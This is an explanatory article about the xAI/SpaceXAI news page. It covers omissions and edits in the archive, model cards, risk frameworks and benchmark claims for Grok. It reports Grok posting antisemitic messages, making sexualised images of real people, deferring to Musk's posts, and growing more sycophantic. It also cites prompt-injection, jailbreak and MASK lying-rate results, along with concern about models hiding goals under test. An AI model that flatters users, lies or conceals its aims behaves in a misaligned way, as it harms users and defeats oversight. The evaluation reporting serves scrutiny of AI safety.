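# xAI News, the announcement page of Elon Musk's AI company

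## What is the xAI news page, and what does it publish?

The xAI news page (x.ai/news) is where Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company announces its models, products, funding and partnerships. Most of the posts concern Grok, the company's family of AI models and the chatbot built on them. The page lists each post with a title, a date and a line or two of description, and links to the full text. The older address x.ai/blog leads to the same list; a copy from 20 March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's catalogue entry *xAI Official Blog* shows links to posts under x.ai/news. The oldest post, "Announcing Grok", is dated 3 November 2023.

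Musk founded the company as xAI in March 2023. Two years later he merged it with X Corp., which runs the social network X. His rocket company SpaceX bought xAI and X together in February 2026, a deal that *xAI Blasts Off* describes. In July 2026 xAI became SpaceXAI, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). In October Musk said he would change the name to SpaceXSI, for SpaceX Super Intelligence. *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (Reuters, 2026) and *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) both connect the change to President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

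### Where else the company publishes

Some of the company's largest announcements appear on X and are never listed in the index. The company's X account announced the July renaming, and Musk announced the October one in his own post. Musk also makes claims about models on X. When Grok 4.5 came out, he called it "an Opus-class model", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Opus had been the top model family of Anthropic, a competitor, until shortly before then.

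Information that users need may also appear on X. On 15 July 2026 the company published the source code of Grok Build, its coding agent (a program that writes and runs code for a user). The programmer Simon Willison found remnants in the code of functions that had uploaded users' material to Google's cloud but had apparently been disabled by then. The company explained what Grok Build retains in a thread on X. The index entry for the release is a single line inviting readers to explore the code.

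Other parts of x.ai carry more technical material. The /safety page holds model cards, which describe each model's limits and how xAI tested it. The log at /api/changelog lists changes to the API, the interface outside programmers use to access Grok, and /build/changelog has version notes for Grok Build. These pages change far more often than the news index. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website*, a tracker that checks x.ai every hour or two, had logged 360 updates by 10 September 2026, a large share of them edits to job listings.

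SpaceX also discloses information in securities filings, where false statements carry legal liability. Before selling shares to the public in June 2026, it filed an S-1, the registration document that the US regulator requires. Willison quotes a passage from the S-1 that gives the monthly payment a customer owes for computing capacity and the 90 days' notice either side must give to end the agreements. The index entry for the company's deal with Anthropic gives neither a price nor a notice period.

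### What the posts are about

SpaceXSI listed 89 posts in the index as a copy stored on 22 November 2026 preserves it. A copy from 1 November has 86. Counted once each, by their main news, the 89 posts divide as follows:

| Main news | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 23 |
| Products and integrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 49 | 55 |
| Funding and ownership | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
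| Government and partnerships | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Research and safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 9 | 14 | 64 | 89 |

"Models" covers posts that introduce a model or a new numbered version of one, including image, video and speech models. New features, subscription plans and API access to existing abilities count as products. A few posts could fit either category. Counting "Grok Imagine API" and "Imagine Video 1.5 with References" as models would raise the "Models" row to 25 but wouldn't change the general picture.

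Until the end of 2025, xAI used the page mainly to launch models. It published 25 posts in 26 months, and 12 of them introduced models. In March 2024, xAI released the weights of Grok-1, the 314 billion numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone could download and run it. Eleven days later it announced Grok-1.5, which could take in 128,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time. Grok-2 followed in August 2024, Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July, each with a single launch post.

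SpaceXAI sometimes publishes several posts about the same product. It introduced Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, and by 26 August it had published four more posts announcing that the model was available in GitHub's coding assistant and on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The add-ins for Microsoft's PowerPoint, Word, Excel and Outlook each had a separate post. In all, 17 of the 49 product posts from 2026 announce that Grok works inside, or connects to, another company's software. Ten more are about Grok Bot, a team of always-on agents that SpaceXAI launched on 11 August. Some of these describe how Grok Bot handles SpaceXAI's own customer support and software purchases.

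The company published 11 model posts in 2026, nearly as many as in all the earlier years together, but product posts went from six to 49. Anyone who reads the index for news of Grok's abilities now has to find the model launches among notices about plans and plug-ins.

The five government posts all date from the second half of 2025. They cover a product line for US agencies, a purchasing agreement with the federal General Services Administration, a partnership with Saudi Arabia and its AI company HUMAIN, a school programme in El Salvador, and a contract with the Department of War. The only partnership post from 2026 is a 6 May notice that Anthropic would get access to Colossus 1, the first of the company's data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. The funding posts cover the Series B, C and E investment rounds, and the ownership post covers the sale to SpaceX.

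The page contains almost no research. In April 2026 the index still advertised "our latest product and research announcements", but the only entry mainly about research or safety is "Biosecurity at the frontier", from 1 September 2026, which summarises tests of Grok 4.6 by an outside company, LatchBio. PromptIDE, a tool from November 2023 for writing prompts and studying how a model works inside, could also count on a looser definition. Posts about models can contain research findings, but the company does not use the page to publish studies as such.

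### The gap in early 2026

The rhythm of posts changed after a 74-day gap between "xAI joins SpaceX", dated 2 February 2026, and the next entry, dated 17 April. Later deletions explain little or none of the gap, because the SpaceX post is the newest item in both the Longterm Wiki copy from 20 March and a copy of xAI's home page from 30 March.

Those weeks were turbulent for the company. SatNews' *SpaceX Consolidates xAI Operations Amid Co-Founder Departures and Cultural Realignment* (2026) reports that half of the founding team had left by mid-February and that Musk confirmed a full reorganisation at a staff meeting on 11 February. SatNews does not connect these events to the pause in posts. The page had gone longer without an entry before, for 132 days between 6 November 2023 and 17 March 2024 and for 140 days between 19 February and 9 July 2025. The 2026 pause stands out mostly because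 posts were so frequent afterwards. The page has 57 posts dated from 17 April to 28 September, about one every three days. The pace then fell again, with three entries for October and one for November up to the 22nd.

### What has no post

Several of the largest events in the company's history have no entry. In the list below, "no entry" means that no title or description in the index is about the event, though a post on another subject may mention it.

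- **The founding.** Musk announced xAI in July 2023, four months after signing an open letter that called for a pause in AI development, as Pringle (2023) recounts. The first post came almost four months after the announcement.
- **The merger with X.** Musk announced it on 28 March 2025, in the middle of the 140-day silence.
- **Grokipedia.** The company launched this AI-written encyclopedia on 27 October 2025. The neighbouring entries, from 25 September and 17 November, are about federal purchasing and Grok 4.1.
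- **The opening of Colossus.** The first data center began work in 2024, and none of that year's nine entries is about it. The name first occurs in the index in May 2026, when the company was renting the site out.
- **The purchase of Cursor.** SpaceX secured an option on this maker of a code editor in April 2026, exercised it in June for $60 billion and completed the purchase on 14 August. The only entry dated 14 August announces Grok 4.6 in GitHub Copilot.

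The index has no post announcing the Cursor purchase, but a reader can infer it from later entries. A 26 August post about Grok Bot mentions Cursor's subscription plans, and a 22 September post refers to a combined support operation.

The page has no entry for either renaming, and it covers some deals but not others of the same type. It has a post on Anthropic's access to Colossus 1, but none on the agreement to supply computing power from Colossus 2 to Reflection, a startup that builds open-source AI, although Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that the agreement runs through 2029. The copy of 22 November also doesn't mention the partner programme that Simplify describes in connection with the IT services firm Coforge.

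The index may also be missing some models. It goes from Grok 4.1 Fast to Grok 4.5, but ClickUp, a software vendor that keeps a list of the company's releases, includes a beta version of Grok 4.3. This is weak evidence, though a beta released through the app or the API would not need a news post.

The company's selection of announcements here is therefore lopsided. The index lists the date Grok became available in Outlook but omits a $60 billion acquisition.

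### How the company revises the archive

SpaceXSI edits old entries in the index. Copies from different dates and the log at Tech Dev Notes show some of these edits.

Changed company names are the easiest edits to spot. The entry for the Anthropic agreement is dated 6 May 2026 and begins "SpaceXSI has signed an agreement", five months before that name existed. A news item from the same week, *xAI is becoming SpaceXAI* (2026), notes that the company called itself "SpaceXAI" in the announcement, a name its writer had never seen before. Four other entries dated before October also use SpaceXSI, including those for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7. Two entries from late May and early June still refer to "the xAI API", and everything up to the SpaceX purchase keeps the original name. The company used "SpaceXAI" from July to October, but that name no longer occurs anywhere in the index.

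Product names change too. In a copy of xAI's *Latest news* from 26 April 2026, the entry for 23 April is titled "Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0". The same entry, with the same date and description, is now titled "Grok Voice 1.0", which matches the numbering of the later Voice 2.0 and 3.0. Someone who finds the April name in a news article or a table comparing models' test results will not find it in the current list.

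Changes to a post's date matter more. Tech Dev Notes first detected the Grok 4.5 post on 8 July 2026, and Axios reported that day that the model was already available, though not yet in the European Union. On 16 July the tracker logged that the company had set the post's date to 16 July on both the home page and the news index. The log doesn't include a reason for the change. The new date puts the launch eight days late in the company's own record. According to the same log, the company added Grok 4.5 to the list of model cards on its /safety page on 15 July, seven days after the launch, but the date now on the post makes it appear that the card was listed a day before the launch.

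The company has also overwritten a post. On 21 August it announced that Grok Bot was now included in its more expensive plans, such as SuperGrok Plus and Cursor Ultra, and five days later it extended access to cheaper plans. The index now lists only the second announcement, "Grok Bot is now included with more plans", dated 26 August. The company also makes smaller edits, sometimes within hours. On the day Grok Bot launched, it changed the product's label from "New" to "Early beta" on the product page, in the index and in the launch post.

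Entries sometimes join the list out of chronological order. The 1 November copy of SpaceXSI's index includes Grok Voice 3.0, dated 14 October, but lacks the 12 October post on the X Subscription, a bundle of Grok, Cursor and X's paid tier. That post was in the list by 3 November. The company either added it late or removed it for a time, because a copy recent enough to include the 14 October post should also have included the earlier one. A 20 October post about using Grok Bot to detect incidents is missing from both copies but present on 22 November, possibly because the earlier copies were out of date.

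The April and November copies show no deleted posts. All 30 posts in the April copy are still listed in November, one under a new title, and all 86 posts listed on 1 November are still there three weeks later. A post that was added and removed between two copies would not appear in either.

More renaming may follow. On 30 November 2026, the company renamed Cursor to Grok Build, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). On 22 November, four entries in the index used the name Cursor.

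## How does the page discuss safety?

xAI's first post, *Announcing Grok* (2023), listed five research directions, three of which relate to safety. Scalable oversight means using AI tools to help people judge answers that are too long or complex to check unaided, for instance by looking up references. Formal verification means proving mathematically that code does what it should, and xAI hoped to apply this to parts of AI safety. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail. xAI also said it would "work towards developing reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use". The same post advertised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject.

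Judging by the titles and descriptions in the index, no later post reports results on scalable oversight or formal verification. The company did return to adversarial robustness and the promised safeguards in September 2026, first in a post about biosecurity and then in the launch post for Grok 4.7. Most of its published safety material is in PDFs elsewhere on its site.

### The LatchBio evaluation

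SpaceXAI published *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) on 1 September, 20 days after it launched Grok 4.6. The post summarises tests by LatchBio. *Verifiable Environments for AI in Biology* (Workman, 2026) describes LatchBio as a company founded in 2021 that builds AI agents for analysing biological data. LatchBio bought a startup called TwentyTwo to form its biosecurity arm, Latch Biosecurity, which offers AI developers benchmarks and pre-deployment audits.

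SpaceXAI calls the analysis independent, but neither company says who paid for it. Latch Biosecurity's target customers are AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with them, though that isn't evidence that SpaceXAI paid for this result.

The main test, BioSecBench-Refusal, mixes routine biology tasks adapted from published papers with 46 red-team tasks that imitate a malicious user's requests. These look like ordinary research, but the hazard is hidden in the attached data or in mislabelled files. A model that only reacts to words like "toxin" will block the routine work and miss the disguised threats. LatchBio describes one case in which the file contained a deliberately mislabelled virus, and Grok identified the virus and refused the task.

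Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the red-team tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. SpaceXAI reports a combined score of 62.1%, averaged over several harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task). The score is a harmonic mean, which penalises a model that does well on one half of the test and badly on the other. Grok took the top three places, each with a different harness, and was the only model above 50% on both measures. On a separate test of tracking pathogens through genetic data, it averaged 53.5%, behind Anthropic's Opus 5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The post doesn't include the names of the models that Grok beat on refusals.

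In its index, SpaceXSI goes further than these results, saying LatchBio found that the model catches and turns down dangerous requests "more reliably than any other frontier system". LatchBio's own headline claim is about the combined score. A model that refused everything would catch all 46 red-team tasks but still score lower than Grok, because it would complete no routine work. Another model may well have refused more of the dangerous tasks than Grok did, but LatchBio's write-up doesn't give the other models' refusal rates needed to check this. The index also omits the word "tested", which the post itself includes after "any other frontier system".

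LatchBio tested the version of Grok 4.6 being served at the time and found it significantly better than the earlier versions of Grok 4.6 it had tried. SpaceXAI's post compares the result with Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.3 but doesn't mention the weaker versions of Grok 4.6. People who used the model in mid-August may have had less protection than the post implies.

No other group appears to have repeated the test. SpaceXAI's own figures are much higher. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model caught 100% of dangerous requests in the company's internal biology and chemistry suites. The gap is probably because LatchBio's tasks were disguised, which makes its figure the more useful of the two. It is also less reassuring, since Grok failed to refuse about four in ten of the disguised tasks.

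SpaceXAI also says in the post that it considers the harm from refusing legitimate biological work "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". Few readers would guess that from the index entry, and it is quite different from the 2023 promise, which was only about misuse.

Three weeks later SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.7 and again used safety as a selling point. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports the company's claim that the model set records on LatchBio's benchmark and on HackerBench, SpaceXAI's internal test of whether a model blocks malicious cybersecurity requests. On the version of HackerBench used for Grok 4.6, that model complied with 6.9% of harmful or dual-use requests (those that could serve attackers or defenders), while the three models from other companies complied with between 22.8% and 35.7%. These numbers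 might be right, but a developer that writes the test and decides which requests a model should refuse has a large advantage over other developers.

### Model cards

Nearly everything a reader of the news index can learn about how xAI tests for harm comes from the model cards on the /safety page. The table includes a model if its card has a date or if Tech Dev Notes logged the card's listing.

| Model | Released | Model card | Delay |
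|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.20 | Before the card | 7 April 2026 | Unknown |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | Listed 15 July 2026 | About 7 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | None |

Most of these dates come from xAI, so a card dated on launch day may have gone online later. The long delay for Grok 4 drew attention at the time. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that such reports are standard in the industry. Since then xAI has usually published its cards promptly. Grok 4.20 was already available in the company's consumer apps when xAI wrote its card, and the news index has no entry for the model.

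The cards contain some unflattering results. In the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI admitted that its earlier cards had reported refusal scores for English prompts only, although it had described the test as multilingual. It also reported that Grok 4.1 was more sycophantic than Grok 4, meaning more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. The rate was 7% for Grok 4, compared with 19% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning on and 23% with it off.

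Results on adversarial robustness, the research direction from 2023, are mixed. The AgentDojo benchmark tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The rate was at most 5% for Grok 4.1, but the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 33%. Over the same period, Grok's rate of compliance with plainly malicious tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm, rose from 14% to 30%. The test conditions may have differed between cards, but xAI did not explain either increase and wrote that Grok 4.20 "refuses most requests". The Grok 4.6 card omits both benchmarks and adds a new set of jailbreak tests, which try to talk a model out of its restrictions. Grok 4.6 did better than Grok 4.5 against standard attacks but worse on StrongREJECT, a public test suite, where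 compliance rose from 1.5% to 3.9%.

The purpose of the model cards has also shifted toward describing capability. The Grok 4 card was almost entirely about risk. With Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI began to say that a model card's primary purpose is to detail what the model can do. The Grok 4.6 card has 21 pages on coding, office work, engineering and search, and 11 pages in its safety sections. Some of those 11 pages are also about capability.

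### The risk management framework

xAI has published four versions of its framework. The draft of February 2025 applied only to future models "not currently in development", and xAI promised an update within three months. The update took six. In the *xAI Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, the company set two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a test set that xAI built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.
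- It must be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a benchmark of lying under pressure.

MASK tests whether a model lies by asking it the same question twice. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a prospective visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks the question neutrally to establish what the model believes. If the model's answer to the visitor contradicts that belief, it counts as a lie.

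Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases. Grok 4.1 lied in 49% with reasoning on, just under the 50% limit. Grok 4.1's input filter, which screens requests before they reach the model, missed 3% of restricted biology questions, but 20% when the question came with a prompt injection. The biology condition is harder to check because xAI didn't specify whether its 5% limit applied under attack.

At the end of December 2025, the company rewrote the policy as the *xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) to comply with a new California law on frontier AI. The new version kept both conditions and adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The August version had focused on events that caused more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

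The *xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective 30 June, dropped both numbers. It adds large-scale manipulation as a risk category, follows the terminology of the EU's code of practice, and requires a finding of "acceptable" risk before public release. It refers to thresholds and risk tiers but gives no values for them. Six weeks later, SpaceXAI wrote in the Grok 4.6 card that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge, though the framework gives readers no threshold to compare the scores with.

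The honesty scores have also become hard to compare. The company reports 1.9% dishonesty for Grok 4.6 on "MASK-Rectified", a variant that doesn't count a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is defensible, since a model asked to play a zoo's marketing assistant is in some sense acting. But it means the drop from 49% can't be read as an improvement of that size. On the new measure, Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5, which scored 0.67%.

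### Criticism from outside

The most detailed criticism is AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, which appeared within weeks of the August 2025 framework. It mainly objects to using MASK as the test for loss of control. Safety researchers worry most about a model that pursues hidden goals while behaving well whenever it might be under test, and a benchmark like MASK can't distinguish such a model from an honest one. AI Lab Watch adds that even if MASK measured the right thing, a limit of 50% would be far too high.

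AI Lab Watch also tested the safeguards. Days after xAI reported that Grok 4 answered almost no harmful queries, the model complied with a direct request for instructions to make sarin, a nerve agent. It later began to refuse. AI Lab Watch suggests one possible explanation, that xAI's test questions were easy to catch because they stated their harmful intent openly.

xAI also edited the Grok 4 card on 21 or 22 August without announcing the change, according to AI Lab Watch. The edit removed the name of an outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and its finding that Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models. The card is still dated 20 August and still cites "third-party testing" for the reassuring claim that Grok 4 is a weaker hacker than a human professional, but it no longer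 names the tester. There may be an innocent reason for the removal, such as an agreement about publicity.

xAI had not replied to AI Lab Watch when the critique was republished a week later. Some of its later documents do address the complaints, whether or not xAI had the critique in mind. The company had claimed, with no evidence, that its security could stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its models, and the 2026 framework instead names the outside security standards it follows. The Grok 4.20 card describes red-teaming by third parties and an audit for deception and sabotage, though it doesn't name the outside testers or give their results. As for the 50% limit, xAI has dropped it and published no stricter number in its place.

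Other assessments concern openness and staffing. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* scored the company zero on questions about the sources of its training data, including which public datasets it uses and how it collects material from the web. The data disclosure that xAI attached to its framework that month, as another California law requires, would have done little to raise that score, because it lists broad categories such as "publicly available Internet data" and names no dataset. In 2026, former OpenAI employees wrote to SpaceX's investors about the company's safety record. According to a press report hosted by Encode AI, their letter cited a Washington Post story that said xAI had "two or three" people working on safety in January. If that was accurate, the small staff would explain why the news page has so little safety research.

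### Two incidents the index passes over

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler. The next day xAI published its launch post for Grok 4, which the index describes as "the most intelligent model in the world". On 14 July xAI announced a suite of products for the US government. No title or description in the index mentions the antisemitic posts.

The company did respond on X, where the Grok account apologised and published a post-mortem on 12 July. Willison noted that the post-mortem attributed Grok's behaviour to a set of prompts, the standing instructions that xAI gives the model, including one telling Grok it was not afraid to offend. These were not the prompts that observers had suspected. Willison also quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that prompts could fully explain the behaviour, because a small change to the instructions does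 not make other companies' models racist. Bicking argued that even if such a change was the cause, its effect suggested a looser approach to safety at xAI.

Six weeks later, xAI published its first full framework. It cites Grok's presence on X as an example of finding and fixing risks in real time, and states that xAI's models "do not exhibit high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world settings. It does not mention the events of July. The Grok 4 model card, published the same day, includes a test for political bias but none for hateful content.

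The second incident began in late December 2025. Users of X asked Grok to turn photographs of real people, mostly women and in some cases minors, into sexualised images, and Grok posted the results publicly. On 6 January 2026, as the scandal grew, xAI announced its Series E funding round and said it was "rapidly accelerating its progress in building advanced AI". In its next post, on 28 January, xAI offered outside developers access to Grok's image and video generator and promoted its quality, cost and speed. Again, the index has no entry about the incident.

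X responded through its safety account on 14 January, announcing that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It said the block applied to paying users too, and that only they could now create or edit images through the account. Neither the problem nor the new restrictions appeared on x.ai/news.

The framework was of little use here, because its numerical conditions covered weapons knowledge and lying. The model cards have a similar gap. In the Grok 4.20 card, written less than three months after the new restrictions, xAI mentions that the model can create pictures through Grok Imagine, its image generator, but none of the card's tests examines them.

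## Do its claims about Grok hold up?

Outsiders have checked only a few of the scores in xAI's model posts, and those mostly hold up. The company's choice of rival models to compare Grok with, and the conditions under which Grok was tested, are more likely to mislead readers.

### How a model post argues

xAI set the pattern in 2023 with "Announcing Grok". It called Grok-1, the model behind the first version of the chatbot, "state-of-the-art" and backed this up with four public benchmarks. HumanEval asks a model to complete short Python programs, MMLU is a multiple-choice test across many subjects, and GSM8k and MATH consist of maths problems. Grok-1 scored 63.2% on HumanEval and 73% on MMLU. xAI concluded that it surpassed all other models "in its compute class", including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a model called Inflection-1.

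On xAI's own figures, this is nearly right. Grok-1 tied with Inflection-1 on GSM8k and beat both named rivals on every other benchmark. But xAI didn't publish the computing power used for any of the models, so readers couldn't check which ones belonged in the class. GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 were outside it, and each beat Grok-1 on every benchmark where xAI listed a score for it.

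xAI then pointed out a weakness in its own evidence. The benchmark questions are on the web, so Grok-1 might have met them during training, and a model that has seen the answers can score well without being able to solve new problems. To get around this, xAI gave several models the 2023 Hungarian high school finals in mathematics and graded the answers by hand. The exam came out at the end of May 2023, after xAI had collected its training data. Every model got the same prompt, and xAI said it had made no effort to tune Grok for the exam.

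| Test | GPT-3.5 | Grok-1 | Claude 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 57.1% | 62.9% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| MMLU | 70.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 63.2% | 70% | 67% |
| Hungarian exam | 41% | 59% | 55% | 68% |

The exam is better evidence than the benchmarks because Grok-1 can't have memorised it. Claude 2 was 25 points ahead of Grok-1 on GSM8k but four points behind on the exam. That might mean Claude 2 had seen problems like those in GSM8k, although the two tests also differ in style and difficulty.

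A single exam has few questions, though, so luck can change the score a lot. If an exam had 40 equally weighted questions, a model that can solve 59% of such questions in general would often score eight points higher or lower. Grok-1's four-point lead over Claude 2 is very weak evidence that it is better at maths, and xAI gave both models a C. The 18-point lead over GPT-3.5 is more likely to be real. xAI also graded its own model and didn't say whether the graders knew which answers were Grok's. A maths exam also can't show whether HumanEval or MMLU questions had leaked.

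Still, this was careful work for a launch post. The posts for Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 contain no similar warning about leaked questions, though one of the later benchmarks needed one.

### Grok 3 and the majority vote

xAI used a fresh exam again in February 2025. According to xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the reasoning version of the model scored 93.3% on that year's AIME, an American maths competition whose questions had been public for seven days. The score has the label "cons@64", short for consensus. The model answers each question 64 times, and only its most common answer counts.

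Voting can double a model's score. For example, a model might answer two questions ten times each. On the first, it gives the right answer four times and six different wrong answers once each. On the second, it gives the right answer six times. Picking one attempt at random for each question would give an average score of 50%, while voting would give 100% because the right answer is the most common one on both questions. Voting can also lower a score, because a model that makes the same mistake in most of its attempts at a question gets no credit for any correct ones.

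OpenAI employees objected on X that xAI's chart compared Grok's score with voting to the score without voting of o3-mini-high, OpenAI's best available reasoning model on that test. TechCrunch reported that both Grok 3 reasoning models scored below o3-mini-high when only the first answer counted. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. TechCrunch noted that those charts compared OpenAI's models with one another.

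OpenAI's employees had the better argument. xAI did disclose the voting, and voting is a legitimate way to test what a model can do with a lot of computing power. But a comparison between companies should apply the same rules to both, and someone who asks Grok a question normally gets one answer. Babuschkin's reply shows at most that the practice was common.

The post also doesn't state how many attempts the reasoning model took to score 84.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, reports that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 80% on the same test and describes Grok's computation as "large but unspecified".

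With reasoning turned off, Grok 3's lead was sometimes tiny. It scored 79.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and Google's Gemini 2.0 scored 79.1%. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Gemini was slightly ahead.

Outside evidence from the same week put Grok 3 at or near the top. It led every category of Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Willison pointed out that this measures what voters like. He also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who tried the model for about two hours and placed it around the level of OpenAI's strongest models and slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

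### "The most intelligent model in the world"

xAI made its boldest claim in July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) opens by calling Grok 4 the most intelligent model in the world, and for models the public could use, independent tests from that week largely support this. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Grok 4 a score of 73 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both had 70, and Claude 4 Opus had 64.

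The best support comes from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require a model to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 15.9%, nearly double Claude Opus 4's 8.6%. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation tested Grok 4 on puzzles that xAI couldn't see and confirmed the result, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. Testing on hidden puzzles rules out memorised answers more firmly than testing on a recent exam does.

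xAI's post said Grok 4 Heavy was the first model to score 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-level questions, but further down it specifies that the exact score, 50.7%, is for the text-only part of the exam. Most subscribers also didn't get Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel and compares their findings. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* gives its price as $300 a month. As with Grok 3, xAI used extra computation to get a higher score, but this time it sold the more expensive version as a separate product.

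On Vending-Bench, which has a model run a simulated vending machine business, xAI reported an average net worth of $4,694 for Grok 4, $2,077 for Claude Opus 4 and $844 for humans. The average covers only five runs, and the post doesn't show how much they varied.

Musk went further than any of this at the launch event. Axios quotes him as saying that Grok 4 was "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything" and, a minute later, that it was better than that. No benchmark in the post covers every subject.

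The post also doesn't mention a problem that users soon found. xAI advertised that Grok 4 "chooses its own search queries" and can look deep into X. Willison reports that when asked controversial questions, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving its own opinion. A high score on the Intelligence Index would not have revealed this. xAI acknowledged the behaviour within a week and told the model to base its answers on independent analysis.

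### Grok 4.6 and the missing rival

The company had fallen well behind by the time it launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026. Artificial Analysis, which had tested Grok 4.3 that spring, published scores in August of 38 for Grok 4.3 and 56 for Grok 4.5 on the version of its index then in use. SpaceXAI said Grok 4.5 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, but Agentpedia, a site about developer tools, found that it rarely came first when larger models were included.

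Five weeks later, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) was worded fairly modestly. The company said the new model matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, with 61 points each, and its chart showed Anthropic's Fable 5 one point ahead. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the same score for Grok on the same day, but ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first with 63. SpaceXAI had left Opus 5 out of both its chart and its results table.

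Grok 4.6 came first in three of the ten rows of SpaceXAI's table, which omits Opus 5. Artificial Analysis put Opus 5 ahead of Grok on two of them, GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, which test long office tasks. Grok's only other first place was on a legal benchmark, where it scored 15.8%. SpaceXAI took its rivals' scores from published results, so it may not have had an Opus 5 score for every test. But Artificial Analysis had one for the index that SpaceXAI put at the top of its post.

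The table does include some poor results for Grok. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests models on tasks in a computer's command line, Grok 4.6 scored 26% and GPT-5.6 Sol 34.6%. Artificial Analysis used version 2.1 of the same benchmark and found Grok level with the leading models, a more flattering result than the one xAI published.

One of the benchmarks, CursorBench, should have come with a warning. It tests coding agents and is made by Cursor, the company that SpaceX was about to finish buying. When Grok 4.5 came out, Cursor disclosed that an old copy of its own code had accidentally ended up in the model's training data, giving the model an advantage on the test, according to Agentpedia, which advises readers to discount Grok 4.5's CursorBench scores. SpaceXAI built Grok 4.6 on Grok 4.5, so the advantage may have carried over, but the Grok 4.6 post reports a CursorBench score of 69.9% with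 no caveat. xAI had openly raised the same problem about Grok-1.

### Twice as fast, at half the price?

Musk predicted in August that the next version would "exceed all current models", as Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports. It didn't, even on the company's own numbers. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), from 21 September, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on seven benchmarks, and Grok comes first on two of them:

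| Benchmark | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (coding) | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (coding) | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| AA Briefcase 1.1 (office work) | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Harvey (legal work) | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

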